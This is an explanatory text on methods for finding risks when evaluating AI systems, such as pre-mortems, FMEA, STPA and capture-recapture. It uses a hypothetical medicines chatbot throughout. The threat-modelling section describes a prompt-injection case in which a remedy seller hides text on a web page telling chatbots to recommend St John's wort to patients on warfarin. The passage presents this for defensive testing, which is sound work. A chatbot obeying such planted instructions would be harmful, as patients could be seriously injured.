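These figures measure agreement with experts, which differs from accuracy whenever the experts are wrong. The agreement may not be independent either. Five of the six consensus statements appeared before 2024 and the model came out in 2025, so its training data could have included the published conclusions. Telling a model to cite only older sources doesn't remove what it has already learned. Speed and Metwally don't discuss this problem among their limitations. A single facilitator judged all the matches. Published recommendations are mostly statements that experts endorsed, so the 95% would be easier to interpret beside the score of a rater who agreed with everything.

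The third part of the study used the hybrid method to write guidance on sports training. Six experts answered a long questionnaire in a single round, and the paper reports consensus on 132 of 143 endurance items and nearly all of the 159 strength items. Its definition of consensus is generous. Sixty of the strength items reached "strong" consensus, which required at least 75% agreement and shared reasons. Another 94 were "conditional", meaning that the ratings varied but the facilitator found conditions that reconciled them. That may fairly describe six experts who all think "it depends", but a facilitator who looks for such conditions will often find them. The study had no parallel panel without Gemini, so it can't show that the model made agreement faster or better.

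The differences in reasoning are more useful to an evaluation team than the percentages. In the insomnia comparison, the clinicians drew on experience and practical considerations, while the model's explanations did not. The pharmacist likewise knows her point about warfarin from watching what patients do. A newer model might well make such points, but if a team replaced its pharmacists with one, nobody would be there to notice when it missed them.

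*(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*, a December 2025 technical report by Khan and Prithula, describes a panel with no human members. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3) scored six things that regulation of AI in education might protect, such as students and institutions, by how much protection each deserves. Each model then received the others' scores and reasons, along with the mean score, and scored the items again. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on rankings, was 0.98 in the first round and 0.996 in the second.

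The first figure seems to rest on a clerical error. The table gives one model's scores as 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, but the model's explanation of its later changes lists different starting scores, with 8 for the integrity of knowledge, 9 for society, 6 for data, 5 for educational processes and 7 for institutions. Its first-round reasons are in the wrong rows in the same way. Moving the scores back to the right items lowers W to about 0.87, below the 0.90 that Khan and Prithula treat as very strong consensus.

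In the second round, the model with the unusual ranking changed five of its six scores. It then matched one of the other models, which had changed nothing, on every item but one. In explaining one change, it accepted "the consensus view" and added an argument for it. Because the models saw reasons and averages together, the experiment can't separate persuasion from conformity, a distinction that Rowe and Wright's 1996 study was designed to test.

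No human panel scored the same items, and the question has no known answer, so even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were accurate. Three models trained on much of the same text may also make the same mistakes. Averaging cancels errors only when they differ, and Bolger and colleagues point out that averaging people's judgements reinforces any bias they share. Khan and Prithula recommend the method for early scoping, followed by checks from human experts, and admit that nobody can currently verify the weights.

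The medicines team could test such a panel with little effort on a question that has an answer. Before the trial with volunteers, the team could ask the models and the pharmacists separately how many patients will act dangerously, then compare both estimates with the result.

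## What is a pre-mortem, and does it work?

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which team members assume their plan has failed and write down why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making, devised it more than 30 years ago for projects of all kinds. An evaluation team would normally use it on a draft design, when most members have stopped looking for faults. Experiments show fairly consistently that it makes people less confident in a plan. Some evidence suggests that it also helps them find better reasons for doubt, but there is very little evidence that their plans then fail less often.

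### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that starts with a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason that nobody else has given, until the lists run out. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

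The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of an earlier book by Klein, describes how to run the exercise. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows the project as a total, embarrassing disaster but doesn't show the cause. Team members spend three minutes writing down possible causes, and the whole exercise takes about an hour. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items first, schedules another meeting for the rest, and rereads the list every three or four months.

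Shorter versions exist. McDermott (2023), of the American research organisation MITRE, fits the exercise into less than 30 minutes and ends by asking each person what they could do to make a fiasco less likely. A worksheet from MITRE (2018) has people describe the failure in vivid detail before they list its causes. Describing the failure first would suit an evaluation team, whose members could otherwise spend the session explaining different failures.

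Klein argues for assuming failure mainly because people who doubt a plan are often reluctant to say so. When a leader asks for concerns, a critic has to oppose the plan, perhaps in front of the person who wrote it. If the leader instead tells everyone to assume the plan has failed and asks why, the same remark answers the question. McDermott saw Klein demonstrate this reluctance at a class in 2022. Klein showed the participants the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned it, hands went up, including hers.

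In one of Klein's examples, a team was building planning software for military air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Assuming failure should also make the explanations more specific. According to the National Weather Service's summary, people who worry about a plan in the usual way unconsciously limit their thinking because they still expect it to work. If someone asks the medicines team what might be wrong with its test, the team would probably say that the sample is too small. If the team is told to assume that the chatbot passed and a patient is now in hospital, it has to describe a particular patient, question and answer, and the test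 could include any of those details.

A pre-mortem protects dissenters less than a Delphi panel does, because everyone hears who reads out each reason for failure. An engineer who thinks the launch date is absurd may still not write it down if the person who chose the date is sitting opposite. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* recommends starting early, because people facing a deadline are more likely to avoid hard truths.

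### Two prompts for an evaluation team

An evaluation team has to decide which failure to imagine. If the prompt is "The system passed our evaluation and then harmed people," the team will tend to look for differences between the test and real use. To focus on the decision the evaluation was supposed to inform, it can use "The evaluation was finished and nobody could use it." Given this second prompt, members of the medicines team might write that the results arrived a week after the launch, or that the manager didn't know whether 93% was good. The case management team that chose to measure groundedness, without planning what to do about a score of 0.5, could have used a prompt like this before it built anything.

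It's better to run the prompts separately, because people who imagine harm usually want more tests, while people who imagine an unread report may want fewer tests and faster results. Neither prompt covers the possibility that a useful chatbot fails a badly designed test and patients have to manage without it. A team that worries about this can add a third prompt, though three are probably too many for one afternoon.

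### Three failures of the medicines chatbot

Suppose the medicines team's draft design measures factual correctness. Pharmacists will write 200 questions, ask the chatbot each one and mark any false statements in its answers. The chatbot passes if at least 95% of its answers contain none. The facilitator announces that the chatbot scored 97%, that the company released it, and that six months later several patients on warfarin were in hospital with internal bleeding.

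One pharmacist writes that the patients never mentioned the warfarin. The pharmacists who wrote the test questions knew which details mattered and included them. The team therefore rewrites 50 questions as a patient might ask them, leaving out any other medicines, and counts how often the chatbot asks what else the person takes before suggesting a dose.

An engineer imagines a patient who did mention her warfarin, but at the start of a long conversation about something else. By the time she asked about her back, the chatbot no longer took the warfarin into account. The draft test contains only single questions, so the team adds ten-message conversations with the important fact in the first message, and measures whether the last answer still reflects it.

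Another engineer says the average score hid the problem. Six of the 200 answers contained a false statement, and all six were among the 20 about high-risk drugs, so the chatbot scored only 70% on those drugs. The pharmacists can keep marking answers the same way, but the team now reports high-risk drugs separately, asks more questions about them and applies a stricter criterion.

All three stories are guesses, and a vivid one can attract more attention than it deserves. The team can check some of them with little effort before it changes the test, for example by reading the pilot conversations to see how often patients mention their other medicines. It should also invite people from outside the project. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes work by Faily and colleagues in which people with no background in information technology readily contributed to pre-mortems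 on cybersecurity. A patient could do the same here. But a pre-mortem can only identify failures that somebody present can imagine, so some teams also use hazard analysis, a more systematic search for failures.

### Where the 30% comes from

Klein cites one paper in support of the method, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened, made people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. Many descriptions of the pre-mortem repeat the figure.

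According to *The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website that reviews the evidence, the paper by Mitchell and colleagues supports a weaker claim. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons, so their results don't support the word "correctly" in the stronger claim. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of 10, the extra three could be the most important, or they could be wrong.

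The experiment also didn't test the pre-mortem, which Klein says he based on prospective hindsight. The figure has changed again since he cited it. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, gives it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

Mitchell and colleagues were interested in both certainty and time perspective, and the comparison behind the 30% seems to combine them. "The chatbot has harmed a patient" makes the harm both past and certain. A researcher can separate the two. "The chatbot will definitely harm a patient next March" is certain but still in the future, while "It is next April, and the chatbot may have harmed a patient" looks back on something uncertain. If certainty accounts for most of the effect, a facilitator can do without the crystal ball, as long as they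 don't let anyone argue that the plan might have succeeded.

### Lower confidence

Dickinson found 278,000 Google results for the technique in March 2018, while his review describes five studies published since Klein's article. The best known is a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique. A control group did none of these.

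*The premortem* reports that imagining a plan had failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing cons alone or both pros and cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most among those who had done the pre-mortem. Veinott and colleagues attribute the method's effect to assuming that failure is certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

A drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. Nobody carried out the students' plan, so nobody could tell whether their confidence was too high at the start, about right after the pre-mortem or too high again at the end. Likewise, if members of the medicines team were 90% sure of their test before the exercise and 60% sure afterwards, they wouldn't know which figure was more accurate.

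Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar result with 53 students who considered a university's plan to give them five days to change their email passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined a complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in groups. A team might therefore be able to collect reasons for failure by email, but a sample of 43 can easily miss a moderate difference. Keysor and colleagues also conclude that their procedure led to better ideas, although they report only ratings of confidence and understanding.

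By far the largest set of experiments is less favourable. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a pilot and three main studies, with 2,345 participants in total. The hypotheses of the main studies were registered in advance. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined failure, while others imagined success, imagined an unspecified outcome or skipped the exercise. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the others to improve their results.

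These participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, so nobody was there to challenge a convenient excuse. Evaluation teams make excuses too. An engineer may write that patients ignored the chatbot's warning, which may be true but blames the patients for the failure. The facilitator can then ask what the team could have measured to reveal the problem before launch.

### Longer lists and better ones

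The strongest evidence that pre-mortems produce better reasons is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

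A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting certain serious risks that people had missed in the historical project the scenario was based on. This comparison is the closest any of these experiments comes to checking whether people's reasons were right.

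The result still rests on one scenario and, judging by the team sizes, between 17 and 25 teams. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests it wasn't superior in all of them.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of assuming failure. A pre-mortem includes silent writing and equal turns, like the nominal group technique. If the brainstorming teams talked freely from the start, some or all of the pre-mortem's advantage may have come from writing first. A fairer comparison would give both sets of teams the same procedure, but ask one set "What could go wrong?" and the other "Why did it fail?"

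The pre-mortem has a less clear advantage over asking people for a worst-case scenario. When 72 people reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a pre-mortem produced no more reasons or solutions than those who imagined the worst case. When 82 people reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan, those who did a pre-mortem produced more reasons.

Dickinson also describes a 2009 experiment by Trotman and colleagues on fraud detection, with 111 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors who used a pre-mortem defined more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. Like Gallop and Bischoff's engineers, they had relevant experience. Ten people who know nothing about patients or medicines may list more risks if they assume failure, but there is little reason to expect the quality of those risks to improve.

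Outside the laboratory, EFCOG analysed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. The teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in a session of about three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' formal registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and the other 112 from later reviews.

The 74% is weaker evidence for pre-mortems than it sounds, because the pre-mortem always came first, and whichever method comes first gets credit for the obvious risks. EFCOG says that other methods produce a fraction as many risks, but gives no data from projects that used them. The risks found in the later reviews were about as likely to be serious as those found in the pre-mortems, so a team that stopped after the pre-mortem would have missed some important ones.

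### Fewer failures?

A longer or better list helps only if the team acts on it and the plan then works better. There is one small piece of direct evidence, a study in which 52 army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half with a short pre-mortem and half with a standard military method of checking a plan. They committed fewer fouls with the pre-mortem and took no longer to plan or finish. But a fault in an evaluation, unlike a foul, which is obvious at once, may not be noticed until months after launch, if ever.

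Other evidence on whether pre-mortems lead to action is mixed. Dickinson reports that Luth and colleagues used them with 187 students in six classes, and that the student teams became better at seeing other people's perspectives and took steps to improve their results. Gandhi and colleagues found no difference in action in a much larger sample. Their participants had no colleagues to hold them accountable, which may explain the different results, but nobody has tested this by giving some teams a follow-up meeting and others none.

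*Pre-mortems* (2018), a blog post by a member of a British government digital health team, shows that a session can produce next steps without making anyone responsible for them. The team was about to begin a private trial of a service, which was not an AI system. Half the group imagined a disaster and the other half a triumph, and each person then had five votes to divide between risks and opportunities. The facilitator told them to vote for things they could influence, which ruled out one risk, the sudden implosion of one of their offices. The group chose three risks and three opportunities and wrote specific next steps for them, but people had to leave to catch trains before the steps could be assigned.

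The team assigned the work later, at its regular planning meetings, and had acted on a couple of items by the time of the post. The service was not yet live, so the post can't show whether the exercise prevented any of the imagined disasters. The team had not invited any users, though the facilitator thought doing so would have been fascinating.

Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, when teams tend to be more open to changing how they work. His evidence for the combination is feedback from 14 MBA students, so the idea is reasonable but weakly supported. For an evaluation, the halfway point might come after a trial run on 20 questions, when the team has seen some real answers and can still change the other 180.

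A half-hour pre-mortem would take only five hours of the medicines team's combined time, so this evidence is enough to justify trying one. For each failure they take seriously, the members should write down what they will measure differently and who will make the change. If the company releases the chatbot, they can compare the complaints with their list to see which failures nobody had imagined.

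## How can a team tell which risks are missing from its list?

Nobody has a complete list of risks for a team to check its own against. But a team can search more systematically than in a pre-mortem, where people write down whatever failures come to mind. It can also have two groups search separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many risks both have missed. These estimates are rough and often too low.

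### Searching part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) spread to hospitals from the aerospace and car industries. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the steps. People from several professions choose a risky process, draw it as a flowchart and list the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects. They score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and the team then recommends changes:

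RPN = severity × probability × detectability

Suppose the medicines team analyses one function of its chatbot, which is to tell a patient how much of a painkiller to take. The software identifies the medicine in the question and retrieves its official leaflet, and the language model uses the leaflet to write an answer. The failures and scores in this example are invented.

| Step | Possible failure | Effect on the patient | Severity | Probability | Detectability | RPN |
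|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the medicine | Confuses two drugs with similar names | Takes the dose for another drug | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Retrieve the leaflet | Retrieves a version that the manufacturer has replaced | Follows an old maximum dose | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Write the answer | Leaves out "take with food" | Gets a stomach ache | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |

The drug mix-up and the stomach ache have the same RPN, although only the mix-up is likely to put somebody in hospital. If the team raised both severity scores by one point, the stomach ache's RPN would rise to 256 and the mix-up's only to 216. Shebl and colleagues use these scores to show what is wrong with multiplying them. The scales rank failures without measuring the distance between ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, and the product has no clear meaning. The medicines team could keep the list, ignore the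 RPNs, and start with every failure that could seriously injure someone.

FMEA is also slow. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical FMEA in healthcare takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. But rushing it can leave out less common failures. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups working on radiotherapy had little time for discussion and mainly listed failures that are common in routine practice, which a team is least likely to forget anyway.

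### Harm when every part works

When the patient on warfarin asked about ibuprofen, the chatbot recognised the drug, found the right leaflet and gave the right dose for most adults. An FMEA team might notice that the answer left out the leaflet's warning about blood thinners. The team is less likely to notice that the chatbot never asked what else she takes, because FMEA looks for ways each step in the flowchart could fail, and the flowchart has no step for asking.

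Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find both broken parts and this kind of problem. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. One such hazard is a patient on warfarin believing that ibuprofen is safe for her. Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls whom. The company sets rules for the chatbot, the chatbot advises the patient, and the patient decides what to take. The diagram also shows feedback, such as the patient's messages and ratings.

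For each instruction or piece of advice, the team then considers four ways it could be unsafe:

| The chatbot's advice on a dose is | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the patient needs it | The chatbot refuses to discuss doses, so a patient in pain guesses |
| Given when it is unsafe | A patient on warfarin gets the usual dose of ibuprofen |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot gives the dose first and asks about other medicines after the patient has stopped reading |
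| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The chatbot gives a daily dose but no end date, and the patient takes it for two months |

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. The chatbot may give the dose too early because the company told it to keep conversations short. The company may never learn of the harm, because a satisfied patient gives a thumbs-up days before she starts to bleed. After its pre-mortem, the team already planned to count how often the chatbot asks about other medicines. The team could also contact a sample of patients a week after they use the chatbot.

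An STPA drawing that shows the chatbot as a single box doesn't prompt anyone to think about similar drug names or old leaflets. Somebody may still raise them in the last step, just as somebody in an FMEA may suggest a question about other medicines. But a team that can do both would do well to use FMEA on the software and STPA on the conversation.

Existing AI tests mostly assess a system's parts. *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025; not the benchmark review with almost the same title) applied concepts from system safety, the field to which STPA belongs, to 791 published measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, with some counted in more than one category. Few covered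 interactions across the whole system, and for each type of harm the measures considered only a narrow set of hazards. STPA might fill this gap, but the review did not test whether teams that use STPA design better evaluations, and its literature search ended in early 2024.

### Attackers, categories and past incidents

Some people may want the chatbot to go wrong. In threat modelling, a practice from computer security, a team writes down who might attack a system, what they want, what they have access to and what steps they would take. Suppose the chatbot searches the web whenever it can't find a leaflet. A seller of herbal remedies could publish a page with hidden text instructing chatbots to recommend St John's wort, which makes warfarin less effective. For a patient to come to harm, the chatbot has to retrieve the page and follow the hidden instruction, and the patient has to act on the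 advice. The team can test each step separately. If the chatbot never retrieves unapproved pages, this attack fails at the first step. The seller wasn't in the FMEA flowchart or the STPA drawing, so the team wouldn't have thought of him by working from either one.

A team can also work through a published taxonomy and ask how each category could apply to its product. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert ranking study, defines 24 risks in seven domains. "Unequal performance across groups" might lead the medicines team to test its product with questions in poor English or with foreign brand names. "Loss of privacy" might remind someone that families share tablets, so a daughter could read what her father asked.

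A team can easily tick off a broad category without finding the case that matters. The warfarin answer contains no false statement, so a team that checks only for factual errors could decide it has dealt with "false or misleading information". *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes a format that makes such cases harder to miss, in which the team describes who could be harmed, what kind of harm, and under what conditions. For the warfarin case, the conditions would be that the patient doesn't mention the drug and the chatbot doesn't ask.

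Incident records show what has already gone wrong elsewhere. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews publicly reported failures of AI agents from the point of view of the organisations that deploy them. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and damage to reputation was the main harm to the organisations. The second finding may partly reflect how incidents become public. A customer insulted by a chatbot can easily post a screenshot, but if a chatbot's advice causes a patient to bleed at home, the bleeding may look like an ordinary side effect, and nobody would report the chatbot.

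The records are also too long to read in full. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares a product with 2,034 incidents and suggests the most relevant ones. It looks for similar wording and for matches on eight features, such as the type of technology and the target users. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other users' private conversations. The medicines team could learn from the same incident, although neither its product nor Character AI resembles a digital wallet.

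GPT-4o rated the tool's suggestions above those from a simple text comparison in 86.2% of 246 pairs. But the researchers had also trained the tool on GPT-4o's relevance scores, so the result partly reflects GPT-4o's consistency with its own earlier scores. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which gives some reassurance but isn't an independent check.

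Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people familiar with AI to plan a risk assessment, use the tool and then revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 aspects, including completeness, but the study had no control group, so an extra hour of thinking might have raised the ratings as much. The participants' comments on what the tool lacked are more informative, and led the researchers to add 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. None of the original eight features would direct attention to patients on warfarin.

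### Asking a language model for harms

Other tools generate possible harms instead of retrieving past ones. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) describe one in *AHA!*. It uses a grid that lists the people an AI system affects in the rows and the system's possible misbehaviours in the columns. They argue that this gives a fuller view than failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the system. For every cell, the tool writes the opening of a short story, which might ask the reader to imagine being an applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected. Crowdworkers or a language model then complete the story with a harm. The opening has to include what happens to the system's verdict, because when this was missing in a pilot, both the crowdworkers and the model described misuses of the system instead of its consequences.

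In the medicines team's grid, one cell might combine "the patient's daughter" with "the chatbot refuses to answer". The daughter might then search a forum and find worse advice. A team thinking only about patients and wrong answers would probably miss this risk.

The researchers tried the tool on five uses of AI, including hiring and disease diagnosis, and collected 4,113 harms from 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3. The two sources produced similar numbers of unique harms but significantly different types, and together they gave a more diverse set than either did alone. GPT-3 is now very old. A current model would probably write better stories, but it might not identify the same types of harm as people. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) likewise examines which categories of impact different models generate, as well as how good the suggestions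 are.

Nine professionals in responsible AI reviewed the harms from *AHA!* and found some that they believed they would not have thought of. They disagreed about when to use such a tool. If a team starts with it, its suggestions may steer everyone's thinking, so it seems safer for people to write their own lists first. The professionals also pointed out that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with reviewing them. The 4,113 harms average more than 800 for each use, and at ten seconds per harm, one person would need over two hours to read those for a single use.

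Tang and colleagues describe Farsight, a tool that combines both approaches. While a developer writes a prompt for a new application, Farsight retrieves reports of similar incidents and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. The developer therefore sees possible harms while the application is still easy to change. But the developer also decides which suggestions to keep, and one who doesn't know the people affected, such as patients on warfarin, may delete an important suggestion.

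### Would another team find the same risks?

If a method were thorough, two competent teams using it on the same process should produce much the same list. In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested this with two teams from hospitals in the same NHS trust. Each carried out an FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. Westgard reproduces the main results, from which it is possible to work out how much the lists overlapped:

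| | Team 1 | Team 2 | On both lists | Shared, as a percentage of distinct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 23% |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 16% |

The teams disagreed completely about the five most important failures. Their RPNs added up to 1,165 and 4,518, so the second team rated the average failure almost four times as high. Shebl and colleagues report that both teams identified the same main steps in the process, so Westgard goes slightly too far in concluding that they differed at every stage. People seem to agree more easily on how a process works than on how it fails. But this is only one pair of teams, and another pair might have overlapped more.

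In the 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues compared the two lists with three years of incident reports from the trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. An STPA team would at least have had to consider omitted doses, because the first of STPA's four questions is what happens when an action is missing. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, far more often than they appeared in the reports. The teams may have been too pessimistic, but hospital staff don't report every error.

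Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in usability testing, where evaluators look for the places a product confuses its users. The usual measure is any-two agreement:

any-two agreement = problems on both lists / distinct problems on either list

*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies in which people evaluated the same system with the same method. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague ideas of what counts as a problem. A team that has defined its construct has therefore removed one source of disagreement, but Hertzum and Jacobsen think nobody can eliminate disagreement completely.

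Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 results on agreement between evaluators, with a median of 27%. He presents this as the level to expect when researchers control little, but it includes studies in which the evaluators watched the same users. The median was 59% in those studies and about 17% in the uncontrolled ones. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* also gives about 17% for loosely controlled studies. Agreement between risk lists is probably closer to 17%, since the people writing them have no recording to watch and have to imagine what will happen.

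Evaluators are somewhat better at noticing serious problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four people analysed the same four recorded sessions and found 93 problems. All four people noticed 20% of the problems, while 46% were noticed by only one. The same researchers' *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998) reports 41% and 22% for severe problems. But when each evaluator picked the ten worst problems from the full set, no problem appeared in everyone's top ten.

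Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals in two groups. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems their group found, and 40% to 50% of the problems anyone considered critical or serious. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% to 30% were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

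These disagreements are a reason to combine lists, because two lists that share only a fifth of their items contain far more together than either does alone. They are also a reason not to treat one team's list as complete, even if the team followed its method carefully.

### Estimating what both groups missed

A team can estimate how many risks its list is missing with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake probably contains many more fish than they have seen. To apply the method to risks, the team splits in two before anyone has discussed them, and each half writes its own list. If few risks appear on both lists, the team has probably missed many others.

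Suppose one half of the medicines team lists 20 risks and the other half lists 15, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 distinct risks. The first half found 6 of the second half's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the risks there are, its 20 risks imply a total of 50. Chapman's formula adjusts this for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of shared risks and N is the estimated total, which is 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47. The team has therefore found about 62% of the risks (29 of 47), and an estimated 18 are still missing.

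With lists this short, chance has a large influence on the result. The usual formula for the variance of N is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

which gives 108, or a standard error of about 10. A rough 95% range for the total goes from the 29 risks already found up to 67, so coverage could be anywhere between 43% and 100%. The team can conclude that its list may well be incomplete, but not that it is 62% complete.

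The estimate also depends on what counts as the same risk. One half of the team might write "patient doesn't mention warfarin" and the other "chatbot doesn't know the patient's history". If the team matches entries loosely and finds 9 shared risks, the estimated total falls to about 33 and coverage rises to 80%. If it matches them strictly and finds 4, the total is about 66 and coverage is 47%. Someone should write down the matching rule before seeing the lists. Sauro found only one usability study that had defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem.

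Chapman's formula assumes that the two halves of the team search independently and that no risk is easier to find than another. Neither assumption holds for colleagues, who have read the same documents and heard the same stories about the pilot, so both lists will include the obvious risks. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

Risks that nobody in either half can think of don't affect the estimate. Suppose there are another 25 that only patients would know about, such as a couple sharing an account and getting advice based on each other's medicines. The lists and the estimate of 47 stay the same, but the true total is 72, so coverage is only 40%.

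The estimate also depends on how the team splits. If all the engineers were in one group and both pharmacists in the other, the lists might share only one risk, and the estimated total would jump to 167, mostly because engineers and pharmacists think about different things. Putting four engineers and one pharmacist in each group gives a better estimate. A team that mainly wants a longer list may prefer to split by profession and skip the calculation.

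An estimate of how many risks are missing doesn't show how often each one causes incidents. In the antibiotic study, two teams each listed about 50 failures, with 17 in common, which gives a total of about 143 by Chapman's formula. The teams had found 83 distinct failures between them, or 58%, so they had missed an estimated 60. "Omitted doses" counts as at most one of those 60, although it accounted for seven of the 22 incidents.

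A count gives a stomach ache the same weight as a fatal bleed. The medicines team could have found 29 minor risks and missed all the dangerous ones, or the reverse, and its coverage would still be 62%. The team could apply the formula to serious risks alone, but members would first have to agree on which risks are serious, and the lists would be too short to give a useful estimate.

The team can check more directly by asking someone unlike anyone on the team, such as a nurse from a clinic for patients on blood thinners, to write down, before seeing the team's list, the ten worst things that could happen. If four of the ten are new, the team should keep searching, regardless of the formula's result. If none are new, it should ask a patient next, because the nurse may overlook the same risks as the pharmacists.

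## How does an agreed concern become a measurement?

The medicines team has 29 distinct risks on its combined list and money for perhaps three tests. To turn the list into a test plan, it has to merge overlapping entries, rank the rest, define a construct for each risk it keeps, describe how the chatbot's behaviour could lead to harm, choose what to observe and set a criterion. Colleagues who agreed that a risk belonged on the list can disagree again about any of these steps. The table lists a suggested decision-maker for each step, based on who has the relevant knowledge or is accountable for the result.

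| Step | Who should decide | Where agreement tends to break down |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | The people who wrote the entries, with a facilitator | Engineers group risks by cause, pharmacists by injury |
| Rank the risks | Pharmacists and patients on severity, people with usage data on likelihood | A common, minor harm competes with a rare, serious one |
| Define the construct | Everyone who will use the result | People accept a label without agreeing on its meaning |
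| Describe how behaviour leads to harm | Engineers and pharmacists together | They expect patients to behave differently |
| Choose what to observe | Whoever will collect the data, with a pharmacist's approval | The easiest data to collect show something else |
| Set the criterion | The manager responsible for the release, after hearing both professions | They disagree about how much harm is tolerable |

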